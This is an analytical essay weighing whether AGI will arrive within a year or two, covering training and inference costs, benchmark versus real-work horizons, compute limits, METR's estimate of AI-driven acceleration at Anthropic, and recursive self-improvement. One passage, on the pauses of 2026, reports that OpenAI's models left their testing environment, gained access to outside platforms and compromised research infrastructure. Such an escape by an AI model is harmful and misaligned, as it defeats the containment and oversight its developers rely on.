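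Ord expected little slowing in 2026 itself. He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and tenfold again after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford larger training runs. New data centres and better engineering would help too. He also warned that METR's time horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on inference, which a benchmark that ignores cost wouldn't show.

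The capability indices showed no slowdown in 2026, and new data challenge the premise about pre-training. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text they did not see in training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from what it did after pre-training, as Ord had thought. But pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Perplexity improved greatly from there to GPT-6.2, and it is better still in an unreleased model.

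Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and a change in how models split text into pieces can also shift the results. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems explain the pattern. If he is right, pre-training stalled for a few years and then recovered, and Ord's first premise fails. METR's conclusion that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration also weakens Ord's last premise, because better research methods can raise the return on the same compute.

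If Ord's premises hold, the slowdown should begin about when he said it would. If a company's reinforcement learning compute catches up with its pre-training compute at the end of 2026, and its total training compute then grows fivefold a year, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would take about 13 months and the one after that about 17. Ord estimates that each increase would help only as much as letting the model think three times as long.

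Steeper curves for reinforcement learning at full scale would be enough to refute him, as would further pre-training gains that improve models without making each task more expensive. Rising benchmark scores in 2027 would not be enough, given his warning about cost.

### The bill for longer thinking

Ord's argument about inference concerns the price of using a model:

1. Much of the recent improvement comes from models that write more before they answer.
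2. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for inference at every use.
3. The price of a new capability will stay too high for most uses for a long time.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compared training to an employee's education and inference to the hours spent on a job. A better education improves all later work, while extra hours on a report improve only that report. He imagined using inference alone to get the benefit of two more GPT-sized steps, each of which would normally take 100 times more pre-training. Every use would then cost 10,000 times as much. An AI that might have done human-level work for $1 an hour would instead cost $10,000 an hour and have little effect on the economy at first.

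His real example was a preview of o3. He said the model wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

Ord expected these high prices to fall eventually, and he expected how fast they fell to determine how quickly such systems spread. Epoch AI disagrees mainly about that speed. It very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. Developers lower the cost by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, shortening the models' reasoning, running them more efficiently and buying better chips.

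Epoch AI's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens, or pieces of text, to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

At these rates, Ord's $10,000-an-hour system would fall to $100 an hour in two to three years, a real delay but much shorter than the 10,000-fold figure suggests. Epoch AI adds that the fall in prices may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. Models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the savings on real work could be smaller. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) used a large dataset of benchmark prices and found that the price of a given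 score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had depended on more expensive models.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes bills that rise because models spend more on the same task from bills that rise because models take on larger tasks. Larger tasks also cost more when people do them, since a week of work costs more than an hour. Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as horizons have lengthened.

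If a human earns $100 an hour, a 12-hour task costs $1,200, and an AI attempt at it costs about $36. Half the attempts fail, so each success costs about $72 on average if failures are easy to spot. If someone has to spend hours checking the result, their time may cost far more than the AI.

OpenAI's spending shows what a company with an urgent use for AI will pay. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The median had risen 62% in a month, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Yet when OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

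Much of the increase in spending came from using agents more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. But spending can't keep growing by 62% a month, because at that rate the median researcher would be using about $780,000 a day within a year.

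The cost argument is therefore weak against forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher, since an AI company would pay human wages or more for one. It is stronger against forecasts that define AGI with a price limit, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, and against predictions of rapid economic change. Cost would become a serious obstacle if AI went from doing frontier tasks at 3% of human cost to doing them at near 100%. If the figure stays near 3% while AI takes on tasks that last weeks, the third premise is wrong.

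### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam's argument doesn't require any method of improving AI to run out. His premises concern measurement:

1. Forecasters predict when AI will automate AI research by extrapolating time horizons from tidy benchmark tasks.
2. On the tasks that researchers really give to AI, the time horizons are far shorter.
3. The gap is growing.

Only the third premise concerns the rate of progress.

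In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment, because researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks and the AI's tools sometimes fail. He also estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. This gave about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the real horizons. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

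A ratio of 33 or 41 equals a little over five doublings. As long as the ratio stays constant, it delays any given real-work horizon by 20 or 21 months if horizons double every four months, and by about three years if they double every seven.

Part of the ratio arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times as fast, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. A forecaster who has already corrected for this difference should apply only the remaining factor, about two doublings.

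#### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's success rates for March and October 2026 allow a rough check. The rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, a larger relative gain than on tasks of two to four hours, where it doubled. The table is based on fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two rates. For the fits, the tasks are assumed to last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

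| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The bottom row is the least certain, because it extends the curve far below two hours. Still, it gives the same 16 minutes as Naam's calculation and fits his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown very slowly. At 50% success, the same data imply that the horizon has grown almost as fast as in recent benchmark trends, where it doubles every four months. So whether the gap is widening quickly depends on how reliable the AI has to be.

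The size of the gap also depends on whether horizons are measured at 50% or 80% success. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, but on the fitted October curve the 50% horizon is about eight times as long. Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI would therefore shrink to between 16 and 24 at 50% success.

The variety of OpenAI's tasks may explain the difference. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents succeed at 72% of technical questions but at only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. If agents often fail at some kinds of work even when the tasks are short, their average success rate reaches 80% only for very short tasks, and the 80% horizon depends mostly on the work they do worst. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically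 valuable work, so a single real-world horizon may not mean much.

Some jobs require high reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. A company with human researchers can discard its agents' failures. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without human researchers, so the slow growth at 80% success matters more for that milestone, unless AI systems become good at catching each other's mistakes.

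Human help complicates the figures further. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The figures could also hide some of the progress if researchers delegate harder work as the models improve.

In its safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google concluded that AI was automating some components of the company's AI research but not significantly accelerating it from end to end. This agrees with Naam's low estimate of what AI can do in AI research, but it doesn't support his claim about growth, because Google's task data cover only one period.

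#### Work that isn't a task

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, goes further than Naam. He argues that even if AI could do every task someone can specify, people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise, and this would limit the pace of progress. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He doesn't claim that AI research is guaranteed to follow the same pattern.

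OpenAI's researchers gave some support to this view. Infobae reports that those who worked on pre-training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts suggest that humans remain essential, though their share of the work may already be shrinking.

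Naam's gap already exists, so it affects any forecast that starts from benchmark horizons. His claim that real work is falling ever further behind is easy to test. If OpenAI's 80% horizon starts doubling every four months, it will pass one hour by June 2027, which would refute the claim. If it keeps doubling every 19 months, it will be a little over 20 minutes by then, which would make a fully automated research staff in 2027 hard to believe.

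### Shortages and deliberate restraint

The last argument concerns the supply of compute:

1. The recent pace has depended on rapid growth in the compute used for research and training.
2. That growth will slow, because money, chips or electricity will run short or because companies or governments will choose to slow down.
3. Better algorithms and AI researchers will not make up the difference.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR thinks AI assistance mattered more. If the economists are right, a limit on spending would remove much of the speed-up, but if METR is right, the company could keep some of it on a flat budget. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, while Naam doubts that AI-assisted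 research will become self-reinforcing.

Spending limits are unlikely to slow progress much in 2027, since OpenAI itself projects that compute growth will slow in about 2028. A shortage of electricity could bring that slowdown forward, because a company gains nothing from chips it can't power.

Chips could become scarce sooner. Epoch AI thinks a compute shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents do. It expects the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to switch to smaller models that improve quickly. But this scarcity wouldn't necessarily stop an AI company from using AI researchers. In a report listed in its *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, so even 1% of those chips could run 330,000 agents at the low end.

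Those agents would also need compute for their experiments, which is a better reason to expect a hardware bottleneck. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may matter more as other limits disappear. The argument about shortages would look strong if AI companies had plenty of capable agents but their models' progress stopped accelerating. It would fail if models kept improving at the recent pace for a year or more while growth in compute fell by half.

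#### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also choose to stop, as OpenAI briefly did in 2026. During the Hugging Face incident in July, its models left their testing environment and gained access to outside platforms. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after seeing early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

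Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%, so restricting one model did little to reduce OpenAI's research overall. The company still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

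A complete pause delays later milestones by roughly its own length, or by less if researchers do other useful work in the meantime. A two-week pause would hardly change even a forecast of AGI within a year. A lasting limit on the growth of compute or capability would matter much more.

Nobody has yet agreed to such a limit, and President Trump opposes Amodei's call for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord promising stronger internal controls and monitoring. A company could keep those promises and still develop AI as fast as before.

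OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity to measure what a limit would restrict. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to report perplexity and use it in future efforts to pace development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes they will agree on common limits. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity doesn't reflect anything that happens after pre-training, and that different companies' figures are hard to compare.

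A deliberate slowdown could begin at any time, including before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. An agreed limit with outside inspection would be strong evidence that a slowdown had begun. If companies respond to the next serious incident with another two-week pause and then release the model, forecasters should lower their probability of a substantial slowdown.

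## Reasons to expect AGI within a year or two

A forecaster can accept that compute is expensive and that agents still fail at much real work, and still expect AGI within a year or two. The reason is that AI now helps to build better AI. The argument is a chain of five claims:

1. AI progress has accelerated.
2. AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration.
3. That help will become more valuable as models improve.
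4. AI will soon do AI research without people.
5. Automated research will quickly produce AI that beats human experts in every field.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main evidence for the first two claims. Forecasters reach the next two by extrapolation, and nobody has direct evidence about the last.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of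 the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, merged code and spending on agents.

The 1.9x acceleration in Anthropic's AECI scores has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. After also considering evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR thinks the company is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that members of the team disagreed with each other.

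The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of 1.7x in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because METR could include the newer models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could make a case that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

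A one-time jump in progress and a lasting increase in its pace lead to different forecasts. Suppose Anthropic made two years of progress in the past year. If the extra year came from a one-time jump, the next twelve months will bring one year of progress, at the old rate. If the pace has doubled, the next twelve months will bring two years of progress, and by late 2027 the company will be two years ahead of the old trend instead of one.

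Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4x when the calculation includes models from other developers. At 1.4x, a year brings about five months of extra progress, compared with about eleven at 1.9x. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would mean that 1.9x exaggerates the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

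METR also warns that the AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, that Anthropic's models are close to the top of some of the AECI's benchmarks, and that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR says 2x could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

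Progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In a separate comparison of trend lines, it found that reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. So a new training method can produce an acceleration about as large as the one at Anthropic, and the acceleration can last for years. This history makes METR's measurement easier to believe, but it also means we can't conclude from the measurement alone that AI was the cause.

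### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Eighty percent of a 0.9x increase is 0.72x, which is consistent with the 1.7x speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Under the 1.4x estimate, the same share of the increase would give an AI speed-up of only about 1.3x.

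It is hard to check this by measuring how much AI helps each researcher. The cleanest method is an experiment that allows AI for some tasks and forbids it for others. METR (2026) began one with software developers in August 2025 but reported in February that the results were unreliable, because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused probably included the people who gain most from AI, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

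Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than for METR, tried to infer the effect from code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers also do work other than coding, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Under one standard economic formula, if coding is a third of the work and the rest stays the same, eight times as much code doubles total output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa tried several models and got a gain above 2x from all of them. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

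Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings but later had doubts. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to estimate how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Researchers still need compute for experiments, so AI has to make them about seven times as fast to speed up overall progress 1.6 times. Tadepalli calculates that a company with gains that large would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

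His figures fit the rule that making researchers *s* times as fast is as useful as having *s*² times as many, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At seven times the speed, 1/49 of the staff, or about 2%, would match the full staff. The median researcher in OpenAI's survey would trade 40% of headcount for the newest AI, which by the same rule implies a speedup of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3x. In Greenblatt's model, that speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%.

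The 1.3x figure is probably an underestimate. OpenAI asked its researchers to compare frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Tadepalli thinks the true gain is slightly larger.

#### Compute for experiments

If AI helps this little, something else has to explain most of the acceleration. Tadepalli suggests it could be the compute that researchers use for experiments, since METR ruled out only training compute. In Greenblatt's model, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.24 if experimental compute grows at twice its usual rate. Anthropic can probably afford that growth, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, as Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

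Multiplying 1.24 by the roughly 1.11 from OpenAI's survey gives about 1.4. That would explain METR's estimate for all developers but not the 1.9x for Anthropic. Reaching 1.9x would require a further factor of about 1.4 from AI or some other cause, so Tadepalli's objection reduces AI's share of the speed-up without removing it.

Tadepalli argues that a company should give its researchers more experiments to run as they become more productive. If Anthropic did that, AI also indirectly caused part of the increase in compute. But this part of the acceleration depends on the company's budget and would end when spending could no longer rise as quickly.

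Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November its new Gemini models had largely closed the gap. If better internal AI decided who led the field, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He admits that a gap between the companies' unreleased models may remain.

Anthropic may soon provide more evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In early November he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. Figures for experimental compute would be the most useful part of that analysis, if it includes them.

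### Will AI's help keep growing?

For now, AI mostly assists people. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR about "signs of life". A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

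The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on how this help grows. In one calculation, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The added speed therefore rose from 0.2 to 0.7 times the pace without AI in six months, and the table shows three ways that growth could continue.

| If the extra pace... | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
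| stops growing | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| grows by 0.5 every six months | 2.2x | 2.7x |
| multiplies by 3.5 every six months | 3.5x | 9.6x |

Two uncertain estimates aren't enough to tell which row is right. In the first row, AI speeds up research but the speed-up doesn't compound. In the last row, one month in late 2027 brings as much progress as nearly ten months at the historical pace.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence against the speed-up stopping soon. But METR isn't confident in the finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. Even if the 12-month finding is reliable, it is weak evidence about 2028, when OpenAI expects growth in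 its compute to slow.

### The AI Futures Project's methods

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. The table lists each method's date and the assumption that most affects that date.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff's own estimates of their gains are accurate and keep growing exponentially |
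| Automation levels | Late 2027 | The share of research that AI leads keeps rising on trend |
| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point on the index adds more help than the one before |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | AI research can keep accelerating without much more hardware |
| Filtered model | February 2027, or later with an extra condition | AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 |

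Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. This method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate until it is good enough at research to count as a SAR. It leaves out any further speed-up from automation, so its dates are too late if research continues to accelerate, but too early if taste is harder to improve than the skills that the AECI measures. Performance on tasks with checkable answers may not be a good measure of whether a model can recognise a promising idea.

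**Labour uplift** is how many times more productive AI makes a researcher. Lifland and colleagues explain that when the group used uplift in August to forecast an Automated Coder, it subtracted one, because an uplift of one means no help, and estimated how quickly the remainder doubles. The result is very sensitive to the starting point. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12x in informal polls, while Tadepalli gets 1.3x from OpenAI's survey. Subtracting one gives 11 and 0.3, which are a little over five doublings apart. If each doubling took four months, starting from the lower figure would delay SAR by 21 months.

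**Automation levels** are Anthropic's own ratings of how much of its work AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

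A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, passes 90% in about February 2027. The dates differ by a year because two points fit many curves. The scale also continues beyond AL4. People still oversee AL4 work, and Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached full autonomy in any area it measured. The last few tasks could delay the rest for a long time.

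The **uplift per ECI point** method extends a trend in AI's usefulness for research. That usefulness has grown faster than AI's benchmark scores, and each point on the index now seems to multiply it by more than the previous one did. If the staff's estimates are accurate, the method gives December 2027. If AI did almost nothing to automate research a year ago, it gives July 2027, because nearly all the gains then came in the past twelve months and the trend is steeper.

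The **filtered model** is the most elaborate. The AI Futures Project already had a model that simulates many possible futures, each with different values for factors such as how much research depends on compute. The model had predicted few of METR's findings. The group discarded the futures that don't match those findings and looked at when the rest reach SAR. Keeping only futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 gives a median SAR date of February 2027. In most of these futures, AI already has the research taste of a typical human researcher. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast later, because it removes the futures with the fastest growth from then on.

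The filter assumes that the 1.7x figure is certain, but METR's range for the total acceleration is 1.3x to 3x, before dividing it between AI and other causes. If AI's true contribution is 1.2x or 1.3x, the filter keeps the wrong futures and the February date is unreliable.

Most of these methods point to 2027, but they aren't independent. Nearly all start from Anthropic's data, and two use its staff's estimates of their own productivity. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if each had used a different company and measure. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if SAR still hadn't arrived by the end of 2028.

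### From AI research to every other field

Tadepalli's main objection is that METR studied only AI research. The AI Futures model treats TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually everything, as one more milestone that AI researchers will reach by doing more research. People who expect AGI to take decades often dispute this, because they think AI will need data from other fields that even a superhuman researcher couldn't produce at a computer. If they are right, METR's findings about Anthropic could all be correct and still give no reason to expect TED-AI soon.

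An AI researcher can test an idea by training a small model and reading its score. But when a system is learning to manage a patient's long illness or run a lawsuit, feedback on whether a decision was good may take months or years, and experts may disagree about the result even then. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

The reply is that a SAR would be better than any human at inventing training methods, including ones that learn from less data. People learn medicine or law from far fewer examples than today's models use, so such methods must be possible. AI companies also already have a lot of text from these fields. It is still unclear how long the work would take.

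The AI Futures Project's numbers leave little time between SAR and TED-AI. If a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028, then a 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the same date means that TED-AI also arrives before 2028 in between half and nine-tenths of the cases where SAR does. A SAR that arrived in September 2027 would have to learn every other profession in less than four months. This is possible only if research speeds up enormously once it no longer depends on people, so the forecast depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

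#### A loop in three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's findings. One is that AI will soon automate AI research, and the other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback loop behind the second conclusion into three stages:

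1. Better models do more and better research work.
2. More research work adds to the total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments.
3. More total effort produces better models.

A version of the equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for compute shows how strong the loop has to be. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software adds *k*% to research labour, that 1% more labour adds α% to total effort when compute stays fixed, and that 1% more effort eventually improves software by *r*% before ideas become too hard to find. Then:

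strength of the loop = *k* × α × *r*

If the strength is above one, software progress keeps accelerating even when hardware stays the same. If it is below one, each round of improvement adds less than the last, and progress slows unless compute keeps growing.

If *r* is 0.95, the estimate for OpenAI, and α is one half, *k* must exceed 2.1, which means that doubling software quality would have to more than quadruple the amount of research labour. If compute matters more and α is only 0.2, the same doubling would have to multiply labour by 38.

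Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed, because Anthropic's staff gained so much from models that were only about two years ahead on the old trend. He changes his mind only slightly about the second stage. The findings count against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But they don't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, because a company whose progress has only doubled would look much the same with or without that cap.

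Davidson slightly raises his estimate of the third stage. If part of the acceleration didn't come from more research effort, AI must have become easier to improve than people thought. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should therefore raise their estimate of the third stage instead, unless hiring or experimental compute also grew faster. Tadepalli thinks experimental compute did grow faster. Davidson is less confident in an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project is, and says one may or may not happen.

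Ramez Naam argued in September that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, citing the economists who attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to spending and other inputs. METR attributes more of the acceleration to AI than they do, but it didn't measure the strength of the loop, so Naam could still be right.

A weak loop can still make AGI arrive sooner. If compute keeps growing steadily and the loop has a strength *s* below one, the equation implies that the long-run pace is 1/(1 − *s*) times what it would be without the loop. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace and a strength of 0.8 multiplies it by five, without an explosion. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with either a loop that never becomes self-sustaining or a stronger one whose effects have only begun to appear. Davidson similarly writes that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't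 keep accelerating.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss the same economic question of whether feedback from AI research could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and Nate Rush have also examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI has increased the rate of discovery. These records are a useful check because anyone can read them and they don't depend on what Anthropic allows METR to publish.

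#### Missing ideas

Another objection is that AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Gary Marcus, for example, has long argued that neural networks must be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Others think AI needs a way to keep learning from experience after training, as an employee does. If AGI does need a new idea, current models could improve for years, and even automate most of the work in an AI company, without becoming AGI.

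Evidence about who supplies the ideas gives this objection some support. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, and METR found no highly significant autonomous contributions by AI at Anthropic. An AI that runs experiments quickly but has no original ideas would speed up the search only until experiments were no longer the slow part. Davidson adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, and researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to discover those.

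People who expect early AGI can reply that researchers who work faster also find missing ideas sooner. Suppose researchers at the historical pace would take ten years on average to find a missing idea, with the same chance of success each year. Their chance of finding it in any one year is about 10%. At twice the pace the chance rises to 18%, and at ten times the pace it is 63%.

The reply works only if automated research doesn't need the missing idea. If AI needs the idea to work as an accountant, its absence might delay TED-AI by a year once a SAR exists. But if AI needs it to develop research taste, there will be no SAR to find it, and people will have to find it with only today's modest speed-up from AI. We can't settle this from rising AECI scores, since a model could lack the idea and still improve at tasks with clear answers. A major training method that an AI had proposed and tested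 largely by itself would be much stronger evidence against the objection.

### Multiplying through the chain

Readers can turn the argument into a probability by estimating how likely each claim is if all the earlier claims are true. The next table does this for three invented readers estimating the probability of TED-AI by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

| Claim, given the ones above it | Sceptical | Intermediate | Confident |
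|---|---|---|---|
| Progress has clearly accelerated | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| AI's help keeps growing | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| SAR arrives by mid-2028 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| TED-AI follows by the end of 2028 | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| All five | 1% | 14% | 41% |

The intermediate reader considers every claim more likely than not but reaches a final probability of only 14%. The confident reader's final probability is more than thirty times the sceptic's, although their probabilities for each claim differ by less than a factor of three.

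These products leave out other routes to the same result. AI progress may have accelerated for some reason other than AI's help and could still reach TED-AI in time, or a new training method could produce another jump. If the intermediate reader gives TED-AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 even if some part of the chain fails, the total rises from 14% to about 18%.

The most common mistake is to estimate the probability of each claim separately and then multiply. The claims are correlated, because the same facts tend to make all of them true or all of them false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each of the five claims has a 90% chance of holding. If it is hard to automate, each has a 40% chance. Each claim is then 65% likely overall, and multiplying the five probabilities gives 12%. The correct chance that all five hold is 30%,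 the average of 59% in the easy case and 1% in the hard case.

So the number for the last claim should be its probability given that the first four have come true. In this example, anyone who had seen AI automate AI research would be almost sure they were in the easy case, and the chance of the final step would be 88% rather than 65%.

An error in one measurement could also undermine several of these claims. If the AECI overstates how much Anthropic's models have improved, then the estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share of it are wrong, as are most of the dates for SAR. A similar measurement at another company, using different benchmarks, would test more of these claims than another extrapolation from Anthropic's data.

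## Base rates and reference classes

Each probability in that chain comes from studying AI models, their budgets and the people who build them. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studied how people forecast their own projects, called this approach the inside view. To take the outside view, a forecaster ignores most of the details, finds a set of similar past cases and looks at how they turned out.

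Kahneman's favourite example was a textbook he helped to write. His team expected to finish in about two years, but the book took eight. One member, an expert on curricula, had made much the same estimate as everyone else. When Kahneman then asked him about similar teams, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

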